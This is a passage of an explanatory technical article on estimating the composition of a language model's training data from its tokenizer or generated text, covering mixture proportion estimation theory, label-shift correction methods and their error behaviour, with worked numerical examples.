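# Inferring the composition of a model's training data from its behaviour

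## What a training mixture is and what an outsider can observe

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece from the text before it. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of web pages, source code, books, encyclopedia articles and scientific papers. The proportions of these sources affect what the model does well and badly, and the companies behind the strongest models mostly keep them secret. A small body of research tries to infer them from outside. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the component that splits text into pieces, and *LLMSurgeon* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses text that the model generates. Both methods are intended for audits, for example to find languages that a developer neglected or to assess copyright risk.

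### Pretraining, finetuning and tokens

Developers usually train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, and an algorithm keeps adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts the next piece a little better. This produces a base model, which can continue any text but does not reliably answer questions. Finetuning then trains the base model on a much smaller collection, such as example conversations, to turn it into an assistant. Each stage has its own data mixture. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers new to the field, describes pretraining data as a foundation of web text to which developers add selected sources such as GitHub code, digitised books, papers and Wikipedia.

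Language models process text as tokens, which are whole common words or fragments of rarer ones. A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens, and nearly all current models use a type called byte-pair encoding. To build one, a developer takes a sample of text and splits it into single bytes. An algorithm then finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often, merges it into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is as large as the developer wants. The result is an ordered list of merges. In the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the 52nd merge joins a semicolon to a line break, which Hayase and colleagues interpret as a sign that the sample contained a substantial amount of code.

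### Shares and their units

*Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) defines a mixture as a vector of non-negative weights k = (k₁, …, kₙ), one for each domain, that sum to one. During training, the next text comes from domain i with probability kᵢ. A domain is any category whose share someone wants to know, such as code, French or Wikipedia, and the fixed list of domains is the taxonomy. The same corpus has a different mixture under each taxonomy, since a French Wikipedia article counts towards French in a taxonomy of languages and towards Wikipedia in a taxonomy of sources.

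LLaMA-1, which Meta released in 2023, is a convenient example because Meta published its recipe:

| Dataset | Share of training | Passes over the data | Size on disk | Share of size on disk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (archived web pages) | 67.0% | 1.10 | 3.3 TB | 69.5% |
| C4 (a filtered part of Common Crawl) | 15.0% | 1.06 | 783 GB | 16.5% |
| GitHub (code) | 4.5% | 0.64 | 328 GB | 6.9% |
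| Wikipedia | 4.5% | 2.45 | 83 GB | 1.7% |
| Books | 4.5% | 2.23 | 85 GB | 1.8% |
| arXiv (scientific papers) | 2.5% | 1.06 | 92 GB | 1.9% |
| StackExchange (questions and answers) | 2.0% | 1.03 | 78 GB | 1.6% |

Wikipedia makes up 1.7% of the data on disk but 4.5% of the text seen in training, because the model went through it about two and a half times. GitHub's share of training is smaller than its share on disk because the run ended before the model had seen all of it.

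A dataset's share of the training data depends on whether repeated tokens are counted. Suppose a model sees dataset A, which holds 100 billion tokens, once and dataset B, which holds 10 billion, four times. B makes up 10 of the 110 billion distinct tokens, or 9%, but 40 of the 140 billion tokens of training, or 29%. Its share of the training mixture is the second figure, because the mixture counts repeats. Gaps of this size are realistic. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that training on the same data up to four times gives nearly the same loss (prediction error) as training on an equal amount of new data, so a developer with a small, good dataset has little reason to avoid repeating it.

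Developers of multilingual models often use a formula to set each language's share of training. If pᵢ is a language's share of the available text, its share of training is pᵢ^(1/T) divided by the sum of these values across all languages. A "temperature" T above one makes the shares more equal. Chen and colleagues list T = 3.33 for the multilingual model mT5. In a corpus of two languages, that setting gives a language with 10% of the text 34% of the training. Someone who knew the exact composition of the corpus and assumed the training mixture matched it would therefore be wrong by 24 percentage points.

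A language's share of the mixture also depends on whether it is measured in bytes or tokens. Hayase and colleagues use bytes, because byte-pair encoding operates on bytes. If a tokenizer averages four bytes per token in English but only two in a language it handles badly, a corpus split evenly between them by bytes is two-thirds the other language by tokens.

A mixture can also change during training. Chen and colleagues distinguish static mixing, which uses one set of shares for the whole run, from dynamic mixing, which changes the shares from stage to stage. For a dynamic run, the training mixture is the total over all stages and does not show their order.

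### What developers disclose

Documentation for the leading closed models contains nothing like the LLaMA-1 table. The data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence about content, which states that OpenAI used diverse datasets and filtered them. Elsewhere the card credits the composition of the pretraining data with part of the model's better alignment, but does not give that composition. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a document for the European Union's AI Act, puts the text at more than 10 trillion tokens, names Common Crawl and no other dataset, and gives no shares by source. The system card for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, from June 2026, refers to a "proprietary mix" of public internet data, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists kinds of source, including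 crawled pages, licensed data and user data, without amounts. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* scores Google 0 for disclosing how it acquires data. *From Tokens To Agents* notes that "open weights does not mean open data". For the open-weight Gemma 4, Google's *Gemma 4* summary describes the languages in the data only as representative of the internet in general. NVIDIA is an exception. Its *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B A3B* (2026) page presents Nemotron as a family with open weights, training data and recipes.

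### Training, generation and tokenizer mixtures

An outsider can usually measure only something related to the training mixture. Luo and colleagues write the distribution of the training text as α₁p₁ + … + αₙpₙ, where pᵢ is the distribution of text within domain i and the α's are the training mixture. They write the distribution of text that the model produces from neutral prompts as π₁p₁ + … + πₙpₙ, where the π's are the generation mixture. Using the same p's in both expressions is an assumption known as label shift. It means that generated code resembles the code in the training data, even if code makes up a larger or smaller share of the output than of the training data. Luo and colleagues expect α and π to differ slightly because of the training process, incomplete learning, or the sampling settings.

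Their accuracy figures compare an estimate of π with the published α. Each score therefore reflects both the error in measuring what the model generates and the gap between what it generates and what it learned from. A high score means the combined error is small, but readers can't tell from a low score which of the two caused it.

The tokenizer mixture is the composition of the sample on which the developer built the tokenizer, and it can be very different from the model's training mixture. For LLaMA-1, Hayase and colleagues infer a tokenizer sample with 23.1% books and 11.3% web text, compared with 4.5% and 82% in the model's published recipe. They suggest that Meta built the tokenizer mainly from books, whose vocabulary is more standard. That is plausible, but the recipe describes only the model's training data, so it cannot confirm or refute the inferred tokenizer mixture.

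Some developers take all or part of their tokenizer from another model. The open model families OLMo and Pythia use the tokenizer of an earlier model, GPT-NeoX. Meta made the LLaMA 3 tokenizer by copying the 100,000 merges of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 tokenizer and adding 27,744 more, so even a perfect estimate from the copied merges would describe OpenAI's data.

### Kinds of access

| What the investigator has | What it permits |
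|---|---|
| Generated text only | An estimate of the generation mixture, and of the training mixture as far as the two agree; tests for distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs |
| Token probabilities | An estimate of how much of a known dataset the developer used |
| The tokenizer | An estimate of the tokenizer mixture |
| The final weights | Unlimited sampling and exact probabilities, plus comparison with reference models, which the investigator trains on known data |
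| Base and finetuned weights | An estimate of the finetuning mixture from the change between them |

Outsiders can observe more about closed models than the table might suggest, because many companies publish their tokenizers so that customers can work out the cost of a query in advance. Hayase and colleagues used published tokenizers to study GPT-4o and an early Claude. Outsiders can't depend on this source, though, since Anthropic kept the tokenizer of Claude 3 private.

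Outsiders can get text from every model on sale, but the model is nearly always finetuned. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that extensive finetuning may make the generated text less similar to the pretraining mixture. An investigator with a base model can avoid that problem, but nobody outside the companies that make the best closed models has their base versions.

### Neighbouring problems

Membership inference is the task of deciding whether a particular text was in the training data. Testing many texts from each domain and counting the hits is an unreliable way to estimate the mixture, because the tests are weak. Hayase and colleagues cite a survey in which many of them performed near chance on deduplicated pretraining data. The tests can also be weaker in some domains than in others. If a test detects code more easily than ordinary prose, the count will overstate the share of code no matter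 how many texts the investigator tries.

Extraction means prompting a model until it reproduces text it has memorised. A long verbatim passage is good evidence that the passage was in the training data, but it doesn't show what share of the data came from any domain. Other researchers had shown that GPT-3.5 had memorised a wide range of copyrighted books. This fits Hayase and colleagues' inference that books made up 6.8% of its tokenizer's training data, but nobody could have derived that percentage from the memorised passages.

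Estimating a training mixture is a form of distribution inference, which infers global properties of the training data rather than facts about single examples. Earlier work dealt with classifiers and image generators. Investigators typically trained many models, some on datasets with a certain property and some on datasets without it, then trained another classifier to tell the two groups apart. Training that many models is very expensive at the scale of language-model pretraining.

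Most research on mixtures addresses the forward problem of choosing a good one. The developer looks for the k whose trained model, θ(k), has the lowest loss on text held back from training. Fully training a model for every candidate k would take too much compute, so many of the methods that Chen and colleagues survey rely on experiments with small stand-in models. An outsider has the finished θ and wants to infer k. Research on the forward problem still helps with this because it records developers' habits, such as giving extra weight to Wikipedia, which make some mixtures more likely than others before anyone has examined the model.

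### Measuring error, and the blind guess

Two measures of an estimate's accuracy are common. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average absolute difference between the true and estimated shares of each domain. Overlap accuracy is 100% minus half the sum of those differences. The sum is halved because every point wrongly added to one domain is missing from another, and so is counted twice. If a model's data were 70% web, 20% code and 10% books, and the estimate is 60%, 25% and 15%, the differences are 10, 5 and 5 points. The MAE is 20/3, or 6.7 points, and the overlap accuracy is 100 − 10 = 90%. Adding up the smaller of the two figures for each domain gives the same overlap accuracy, 60 + 20 + 10. An estimate can have a high overlap accuracy and still be far off for a small domain, as it is here, where the estimated share of books is 50% higher than the true share.

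A worse problem with MAE is that it shrinks as the taxonomy grows. With n domains, it equals twice the misplaced share divided by n, so it can never exceed 2/n. Luo and colleagues tested their method on StarCoder, a code model, with 87 programming languages as the domains. They report an MAE of 0.018 and take it as a sign that the method still filters out irrelevant domains, but the largest MAE possible with 87 domains is 0.023. Their overlap accuracy in the same test, 30%, is the figure to rely on.

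Even overlap accuracy has no meaning until one knows what a person could score without looking at the model. LLaMA-1 shows how much this matters. Luo and colleagues merge Common Crawl and C4 into a single web domain, which leaves six domains with web at 82%. Their estimate for the 7-billion-parameter version scores 95.14%. Here is what some blind guesses would score against the same recipe:

| Guess for LLaMA-1 | Overlap accuracy |
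|---|---|
| Equal shares for all six domains | 34.7% |
| Everything is web text | 82.0% |
| The published shares of another model, OLMo-1B | 90.2% |
| Estimate by Luo and colleagues | 95.14% |

The method reduces error by about 93% compared with assuming that every data source has an equal share, and by half compared with assuming another model's mixture. The second comparison is fairer because anyone auditing a language model already knows that such models learn mostly from the web.

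The blind guess also explains some of the weak results. Luo and colleagues adapted eleven existing methods, most of them membership tests, to estimate the same mixture by counting hits. The methods scored between 28% and 40% on this model, and five were within 0.6 points of the score for equal shares. A test that flags texts at about the same rate in every domain will produce equal shares whatever the model learned from, so those five scores are what we would expect from methods that detected almost nothing.

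## Estimating proportions in a mixture: the theory and its conditions

Suppose an investigator has a large sample of text from a model and a large sample of GitHub code, and wants to know how much of the model's text is code of that kind. There is no clean sample of everything else. Statisticians call this problem mixture proportion estimation and write it as

F = (1 − κ)G + κH.

F is the distribution of all the text, H is the distribution of the known component (here GitHub code), G is the distribution of the rest, and κ is the known component's share of the text, which the investigator wants to estimate. The investigator can sample F and H but not G. The same problem turns up in many fields. Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, give the example of estimating the share of positive comments about a product from some labelled positive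 reviews and some unlabelled reviews. Jain, White and colleagues (2016), in *Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions*, ask what fraction of a species' proteins are enzymes.

### Why the share is not identifiable

Even unlimited samples of F and H don't determine κ. Take any amount δ of H, up to κ, and count it as part of the rest. Then

F = (1 − κ + δ)G′ + (κ − δ)H, where G′ = [(1 − κ)G + δH] / (1 − κ + δ).

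G′ is a valid distribution, so a share of κ − δ fits the data exactly as well as κ does.

The data do set an upper limit. Let f(x), g(x) and h(x) be the probabilities of a document x under F, G and H. If a share k of the text came from H, the rest must account for f(x) − k·h(x), which can't be negative for any document. So k can't exceed the lowest value of f(x)/h(x). Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, a paper on spotting unusual cases in contaminated data, built their theory on this limit. It is the maximal proportion of H in F:

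κ(F|H) = inf f(x)/h(x), over all x with h(x) > 0.

The infimum, "inf", is the lowest value the ratio reaches or approaches. Jain and colleagues proved that every share above zero and up to κ(F|H) is compatible with the data. A likelihood curve should therefore be flat up to κ(F|H) and fall after it.

To find out when the limit equals the true share, divide the mixture equation by h(x):

f(x)/h(x) = κ + (1 − κ) g(x)/h(x).

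Since κ is a constant, the left side is lowest where g(x)/h(x) is lowest, which gives

κ(F|H) = κ + (1 − κ) κ(G|H).

If G contains no H, a condition called irreducibility, then κ(G|H) is zero and the maximal proportion, κ(F|H), equals the true share. The true share can then be determined from F and H alone, and the investigator can sample both.

Now suppose irreducibility fails. A corpus is 60% H and 40% G, but a quarter of G is itself text distributed like H. The formula gives 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7, so a perfect estimator with unlimited data returns 70%. Here is the same case with three kinds of document:

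| Kind of document | Share of H | Share of G | Share of F | F ÷ H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 80% | 20% | 56% | 0.70 |
| Code and prose | 20% | 35% | 26% | 1.30 |
| Prose only | 0% | 45% | 18% | no limit |

The lowest ratio is 0.70, in the first row. The samples of F and H do not show that ten of those seventy points came through G.

The extra ten points are an error if the domains are sources, such as GitHub and Common Crawl. The right answer is then 60%, because the crawled code did not come from GitHub. If the domains are kinds of text, 70% fairly describes how much of the corpus resembles GitHub code. An auditor has to choose between these definitions before calling an estimate accurate.

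The bias can only be upward, since κ(G|H) can't be negative. If the sample of H is representative, a maximal proportion of 70% therefore refutes a claim that 80% of the data came from H, but not a claim that 5% did. Blanchard, Lee and Scott also give a one-sided confidence interval, valid for any distributions, for the share of the unknown part.

Sanderson and Scott (2013), in *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection*, note that irreducibility holds whenever H produces some cases that G never does. They give the example of handwriting, where a neatly written digit couldn't be mistaken for any other. Irreducibility can also hold when both distributions cover the same range of cases, for instance when they are bell curves with different means and H is at least as wide as G.

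Zhu and colleagues give three applications in which irreducibility fails. In radiation detection, the background emits gamma rays at all the energies of the source of interest and at others too. In marketing, no set of customer characteristics guarantees a purchase. In public health, people underreport some conditions whatever their characteristics. In each case, no observation is certain to belong to H, which Zhu and colleagues show is equivalent to a failure of irreducibility. The same problem arises with text when web pages copy a source. For example, if every kind of Wikipedia article also appears on mirror sites, a crawl contains some of the Wikipedia distribution.

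### Estimators and their convergence

Blanchard, Lee and Scott proposed an estimator that searches for the set of documents S with the lowest ratio F(S)/H(S). The estimate converges to κ(F|H) for any pair of distributions, but can do so arbitrarily slowly, because the ratio may approach its lowest value only among very rare documents, which a sample may not contain. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes the estimator as computationally infeasible.

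A stronger condition is that an anchor set exists, meaning a set of documents with positive probability under H and zero probability under G. Clayton Scott proved in 2015 that, under this condition, the estimator's error shrinks at least as fast as √(log n / n), where n is the size of the smaller sample. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues incorporated that work into a longer paper, *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2016).

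Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari (2016), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions*, designed an estimator that is practical to compute. For each candidate share, it subtracts that amount of H from F, rescales the remainder, and measures how far the remainder is from a genuine distribution. The distance is zero up to the maximal proportion and grows beyond it, because the subtraction then leaves negative probabilities. The method represents each distribution as an average of features in a kernel space, so the distance can be computed with a standard quadratic program. The error shrinks as 1/√n under a condition the paper calls separability, which extends the anchor-set idea from sets to functions. If the condition holds only approximately, some bias remains however large the samples are. Garg and colleagues found that the method performs poorly on high-dimensional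 data and scales badly to large datasets, and both problems apply to text.

Newer methods reduce each document to a single number by training a classifier to tell samples of H from samples of F. Blanchard, Lee and Scott explain that this works even though F contains H, because f(x)/h(x) is a constant plus a multiple of g(x)/h(x), so both ratios rank documents in the same order.

Garg and colleagues' method, Best Bin Estimation, applies such a classifier to held-out samples. For every threshold c, it computes the fraction of F scoring above c and divides by the fraction of H scoring above c. If q_F, q_H and q_G are those fractions for each distribution, then

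q_F(c)/q_H(c) = κ + (1 − κ) q_G(c)/q_H(c).

The extra term disappears if some threshold has part of H above it and none of G. Garg and colleagues call the region above such a threshold a pure positive bin, and when one exists, the error shrinks as 1/√n. A higher threshold usually gives a purer bin but with fewer documents. The method chooses the threshold that minimises the ratio plus a margin for sampling error.

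The trade-off can be severe. Suppose the true share is 60%, and the scores follow bell curves of standard deviation 1, centred at 1 for H and at 0 for G. With 2,048 documents from F and 2,048 from H, these are the results at three fixed thresholds:

| Threshold | Part of H above it | Estimate, apart from noise | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 72.7% | 2.7 points |
| 2 | 15.9% | 65.7% | 5.4 points |
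| 3 | 2.3% | 62.4% | 14.6 points |

These distributions satisfy irreducibility, so the bias would vanish at a high enough threshold. But at a threshold of 3, only about 47 of the 2,048 documents from H remain, and the noise is much larger than the bias it replaces.

Garg and colleagues report that their method beat earlier ones on a range of image and text datasets they adapted to the problem. Researchers still use it, for example to estimate a marginal prevalence in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026).

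### When irreducibility fails

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility*, change the problem into one that satisfies the condition. They choose a set of documents A, take the part of G that falls in A, and reassign it to H. What is left of G has no documents in A, while the enlarged H does, so the new pair is irreducible. The maximal proportion becomes

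κ′ = κ + (1 − κ) G(A),

which is closer to the truth than before if G(A) is less than κ(G|H). In the example above, reassigning all of G's code-only documents gives 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 68%, a small improvement on 70%. Choosing a narrower group of code documents, with only 2% of G in it, would give 60.8%. Yao and colleagues use a classifier between F and H to find a suitable set. The exact construction needs a sample of the reassigned part of G, though, and nobody has one, so a practical version can only approximate it.

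Zhu and colleagues instead use outside knowledge, in the form of an expert's upper bound on the probability that each document in F came from H. Their method randomly keeps each document with a probability equal to its bound and discards the rest. It then runs an ordinary estimator on the kept documents and multiplies the result by the fraction kept. Discarding removes text that must have come from G, including the H-like part that caused the bias.

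In the example, code-only documents make up 56% of F, of which 48 points came from H, so the true probability that a code-only document came from H is 48/56, or 86%. If the expert knows this figure, the method keeps 86% of the code-only documents and all the others, for a total of 92% of F. The maximal proportion of H in the documents kept is 65.2%, and 0.92 × 65.2% gives 60%, the true share. A looser bound of 95% would give 66.5%. Zhu and colleagues prove that a valid but loose bound never makes the bias worse. An invalid bound, here one below 86%, can make the estimate too low. For example, a bound of 80% would give 56%.

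Their suggested sources for the bound include physical models of background radiation and an annotator who can label part of the data. Neither is well suited to inferring the composition of training data. A developer could look up where some of its training documents came from, but an outsider can't, and newly generated text has no source to look up.

### Which assumptions the data can test

Irreducibility is a condition on G, which nobody can sample. Kanamori, Hirose and Yamamoto (2026) point out in *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* that samples of F and H determine at most κ(F|H), so these samples can't show whether G contains some H unless the investigator already knows the true share or G itself. Anchor sets are no easier to check, because finding no G documents of some kind in a finite sample doesn't prove their probability is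 exactly zero.

Kanamori and colleagues start with several mixtures of the same components in different, unknown proportions, with no pure sample of any component. They assume that each component has at least one pair of features that are statistically independent within it, an assumption that has testable consequences. Mixing components usually makes features dependent. In a mixture of English and French documents, for example, the frequencies of "the" and "le" are negatively related even if they are independent within each language. The method therefore searches for weighted combinations of the mixtures, with negative weights allowed, in which the dependence disappears. Under further conditions on the components, any such combination is a pure component.

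An investigator can then test the candidate on held-out data. If the two features are clearly dependent there, the candidate is wrong. Passing the test doesn't prove that the hidden component has independent features, as Kanamori and colleagues note. Their main real-data experiments use measurements of cells. To apply the method to training data, an investigator would need at least as many different mixtures as domains, plus features that are independent within whole domains of text. Such features may be hard to find, because topic, length and style are related in ordinary writing.

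Sampling the missing component is a far better solution. Sanderson and Scott show that with samples of both G and H, the two distributions only need to differ. The share of G is then

[1 − κ(F|H)] / [1 − κ(G|H)].

In the running example this is (1 − 0.7)/(1 − 0.25) = 40%, which is correct. The overlap no longer biases the answer, because the investigator can measure it.

### Correcting a classifier's counts

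Most work on training mixtures assumes that the investigator has samples of every domain in the taxonomy. A classifier trained on those samples can then be run on the unknown text to count how much of it falls in each domain. The resulting shares are biased because classifiers make mistakes, but the investigator can measure these mistakes and correct for them.

The derivation again assumes label shift, this time between the labelled collection and the unknown text. Each domain's text is then the same in both, so the classifier makes the same mistakes at the same rates. Let Cⱼᵢ be the fraction of documents from domain j that the classifier assigns to domain i, so that C is the confusion matrix. Let πⱼ be the unknown share of domain j, and μᵢ the fraction of the unknown text that the classifier assigns to domain i. By the law of total probability,

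μᵢ = C₁ᵢπ₁ + C₂ᵢπ₂ + … + Cₙᵢπₙ,

or, for all domains at once,

μ = Cᵀπ.

The classifier's average output μ equals Cᵀπ, where C is the confusion matrix and π is the vector of shares. If C is invertible, π = (Cᵀ)⁻¹μ. These shares always sum to one because each row of C does, but sampling noise can make some of them negative. It is better to find the π that brings Cᵀπ closest to μ while requiring every share to be at least zero and the total to be one. Luo and colleagues apply this kind of correction to generated text, and it works equally well on membership test scores.

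With two domains the formula is simple. Let t be the true positive rate, the fraction of code that the classifier labels as code, and let r be the false positive rate, the fraction of other text that it labels as code. Then μ = tπ + r(1 − π), and so

π = (μ − r)/(t − r).

If t = 0.9, r = 0.2 and code makes up 10% of the text, the classifier labels 0.09 + 0.18 = 27% of it as code, an error of 17 points. The correction gives (0.27 − 0.2)/0.7 = 10%. If code makes up 70%, the raw count is 69%, which is almost right only because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. At these rates they cancel exactly when the share of code is two-thirds. A raw count that matches the truth on one model is therefore no evidence that the method works on others.

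### Matrix inversion and expectation-maximisation

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, named this approach black-box shift estimation and proved that it converges to the true shares. It requires label shift, an invertible confusion matrix, and a labelled collection that includes every domain in the unknown text. If these conditions hold, the classifier can be biased, inaccurate or badly calibrated. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that, after submitting the paper, they learned of an epidemiological version from 1966.

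The main alternative uses the classifier's probabilities for each document. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, published it in 2002. It is a case of expectation-maximisation, or EM, a general procedure for finding the parameters that make the data most likely when some information is missing. Here the missing information is each document's domain. The algorithm has these steps:

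1. Start with the domain shares of the labelled collection.
2. For each document, multiply the classifier's probability for each domain by the current share divided by the labelled share, then rescale the results to sum to one.
3. Average these adjusted probabilities over all documents to get new shares.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the shares stop changing.

For example, the classifier with rates of 0.9 and 0.2 might be trained on equal amounts of code and other text, then applied to an unknown text that is 70% code. Under the equal shares in the training data, a document labelled as code has an 82% chance (0.9/1.1) of being code, and any other document has an 11% chance. Since 69% of documents get the code label, the first average is 60%. Using 60% in step 2 raises the chances to 87% and 16%, and the next average is 65%. The averages then rise to 67% and 69% and converge to 70%. Because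 this classifier has only two possible outputs, matrix inversion gives the same answer, and does so in a single step. The methods differ when the classifier reports graded probabilities, because EM treats a document with a 99% chance of being code differently from one with a 55% chance.

Saerens and colleagues compared the methods on artificial data with two equally common classes in training. They used test sets of 1,000 cases and averaged ten runs:

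| True share | EM | Confusion matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% |
| 30% | 33.0% | 34.4% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| 70% | 66.8% | 64.8% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% |

Over all nine shares they tried, from 10% to 90%, the average estimates were off by 2.6 points for EM and 4.9 for the confusion matrix. Both did much better than assuming the share had stayed at 50%, which would be off by 22 points. At the extremes, both methods err towards 50%. For the confusion matrix, this is probably because Saerens and colleagues measured it on the training set. A classifier makes fewer mistakes on examples it has trained on, so the correction was too weak. Lipton and colleagues avoid this by measuring the matrix on held-out examples.

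EM, however, needs calibrated probabilities, which neural networks often don't produce. If a classifier is calibrated, then of the documents to which it gives an 80% chance of being code, 80% are code. In *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) first corrected the probabilities by dividing the network's raw scores by a constant and adding an offset for each class, with the constant and offsets fitted on held-out data. With this correction, EM beat the matrix methods on several image datasets, including photographs used to diagnose eye disease. They also proved that the likelihood is concave, so EM can't get stuck at a local peak below the maximum. Saerens and colleagues had warned that such peaks might exist.

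Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) explained the difference in accuracy in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*. With a calibrated classifier, both methods work only if no domain's pattern of outputs is a weighted sum of the other domains' patterns. EM does better because the confusion-matrix method loses information by sorting documents into a few categories. In their experiments, EM's mean squared error was two to ten times lower, so its typical error was about 1.4 to 3.2 times smaller. They used synthetic data and small images, so the size of the gain on text is uncertain. They also worked out a case in which EM's error is proportional both to the miscalibration and to how far the true shares have moved from the shares in the labelled data. The errors in the table above follow that pattern and are largest at 10% and 90%.

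*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) still lists these two approaches as the state of the art among methods that work with any finished classifier. Neither can correct the error that arises when the label shift assumption fails. Held-out examples come from the labelled collection, so calibrating on them doesn't help if the model's code differs from human code.

### Sampling error and conditioning

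The two-domain formula divides by t − r, and so it magnifies the noise in μ. For n documents, the standard error of the estimated share is

√[μ(1 − μ)/n] / (t − r).

Suppose the investigator has 2,048 documents and the true share is 70%. With rates of 0.9 and 0.2, μ is 0.69 and its standard error is 1.02 points. Dividing by the difference between the rates, 0.7, gives a standard error of 1.5 points for the estimated share. With rates of 0.55 and 0.45, μ is 0.52 and its standard error is similar, at 1.10 points, but dividing by 0.1 gives 11 points. The weaker classifier would need about 117,000 documents to match the better one. An error-free classifier would have a standard error of 1.0 point on the original 2,048 documents, and would need only about half of them to match the better classifier's 1.5 points.

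Those figures assume that the investigator knows t and r exactly. If they estimate both from 500 labelled documents in each domain, the total standard errors rise to about 2.1 and 20 points. For the weaker classifier, most of the uncertainty then comes from the labelled documents, and generating more text from the model won't remove it.

A violation of label shift also causes a magnified error. Suppose the model writes slightly unusual code, and the true positive rate on it is five points lower than on human code. The better classifier's estimate falls from 70% to 65%, while the weaker classifier's falls from 70% to 35%. More samples don't reduce this error either, and the standard error doesn't reflect it. A weak classifier is therefore a poor basis for an audit even when generated text is plentiful.

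With more than two domains, the size of the magnification depends on the matrix as a whole. Lipton and colleagues bound the squared error by a constant times

(1/σ²) × [‖w‖² log(n)/n + k log(m)/m],

where n is the number of labelled documents, m the number of unlabelled ones, and k the number of domains. The vector w holds the ratio of the new share to the labelled share for each domain, and ‖w‖ is its length. The important quantity is σ, the smallest singular value of the matrix, which measures how much the classifier's outputs change when the shares change in the direction hardest to detect. Their matrix also includes the domain shares of the labelled collection. For an error-free classifier σ equals the smallest of those shares, so a domain with few labelled examples makes the bound worse. If the classifier can't distinguish some domains at all, σ is zero and the method has no unique answer.

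A poorly conditioned matrix, one with a very small σ, doesn't spoil every share equally. Take a classifier that recognises code but barely separates web pages from books:

| True domain | Assigned to web | Assigned to books | Assigned to code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 52% | 46% | 2% |
| Books | 46% | 52% | 2% |
| Code | 5% | 5% | 90% |

Suppose the true shares are 60% web, 20% books and 20% code. The classifier assigns 41.4% of the text to web, 39.0% to books and 19.6% to code. With 2,048 documents and a known matrix, the estimated share of code has a standard error of 1.0 point, as does the estimated combined share of web and books. The separate estimates for web and books each have a standard error of about 16 points. An investigator with this classifier could report the combined share with confidence but shouldn't publish a figure for books.

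Requiring non-negative shares removes impossible answers and usually reduces the error, but it can make an uninformative result look definite. With rates of 0.55 and 0.45 and a true code share of 10%, the unconstrained estimate would be negative about 18% of the time, and the constrained estimate would then be exactly zero. Someone checking whether a developer used a certain kind of data could easily misread that zero as evidence that the developer didn't.

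The investigator can check the matrix in advance, since it comes from labelled data. The investigator can also compare two unlabelled collections of text without estimating their domain shares. Lipton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, two collections have the same shares exactly when the classifier's outputs have the same distribution on both. A standard two-sample test on the outputs can therefore detect a change in the mixture, for example between two versions of a model, but it can't distinguish a change in the shares from a change in how the model writes within a domain.

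### A domain missing from the list

Taxonomies are never complete, and the correction has to assign every document somewhere. Suppose a fraction ε of the text comes from an unlisted domain, and the classifier's average output on that domain is u. If π now gives the shares within the listed part of the text, the average output overall is

μ = (1 − ε)Cᵀπ + εu,

and inverting the matrix gives

π̂ = (1 − ε)π + ε(Cᵀ)⁻¹u.

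The estimate equals the true shares of the listed domains plus the unlisted share, which is divided among the listed domains according to (Cᵀ)⁻¹u. The added amounts sum to ε, so the estimated shares still total 100% and look complete.

For example, suppose a text is 56% code, 24% prose and 20% mathematical notation, but only code and prose are on the list. If the classifier labels 90% of the code, 20% of the prose and half of the mathematics as code, the correction gives 64.6% code and 35.4% prose. A weak classifier can produce a much larger error. If it labels 55% of the code, 45% of the prose and 70% of the mathematics as code, the formula gives 106% code, which the constraint reduces to 100%.

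An impossible value like 106% is a warning, but only if the investigator looks at the unconstrained answer. Usually no such value appears, because a classifier with one output per domain gives as many equations as unknowns, and an invertible matrix always solves them exactly. Extra outputs provide a check. *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators* (2023) notes that the matrix method extends naturally to classifiers with more outputs than domains. With 20 outputs and 6 domains, the shares must satisfy 20 equations. If no set of shares satisfies them to within sampling error, either a domain is missing or the text within some domain has changed. A good fit is less informative, because an unlisted domain whose outputs resemble a blend of the listed ones would produce no mismatch.

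Sanderson and Scott use the maximal proportion to estimate the missing share directly. They treat each listed domain in turn as H and everything else, known or unknown, as G. The estimated share of that domain is κ(F|H), and the unlisted domain's share is one minus the sum of these estimates. This requires irreducibility for every domain, meaning that no mixture of the other domains, including the unlisted one, may contain any of it. If the condition fails, every affected share comes out too high, and the unlisted domain's share comes out too low by the sum of the errors. With ten listed domains, overestimates of two percentage points each would reduce the estimate for an unlisted domain with 20% of the text to zero.

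## Estimating the pretraining mixture from generated text

An investigator who can only read a model's output can still try to estimate its training mixture. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Generate many texts from the model, starting each one from a start-of-text marker, a single token or a neutral phrase.
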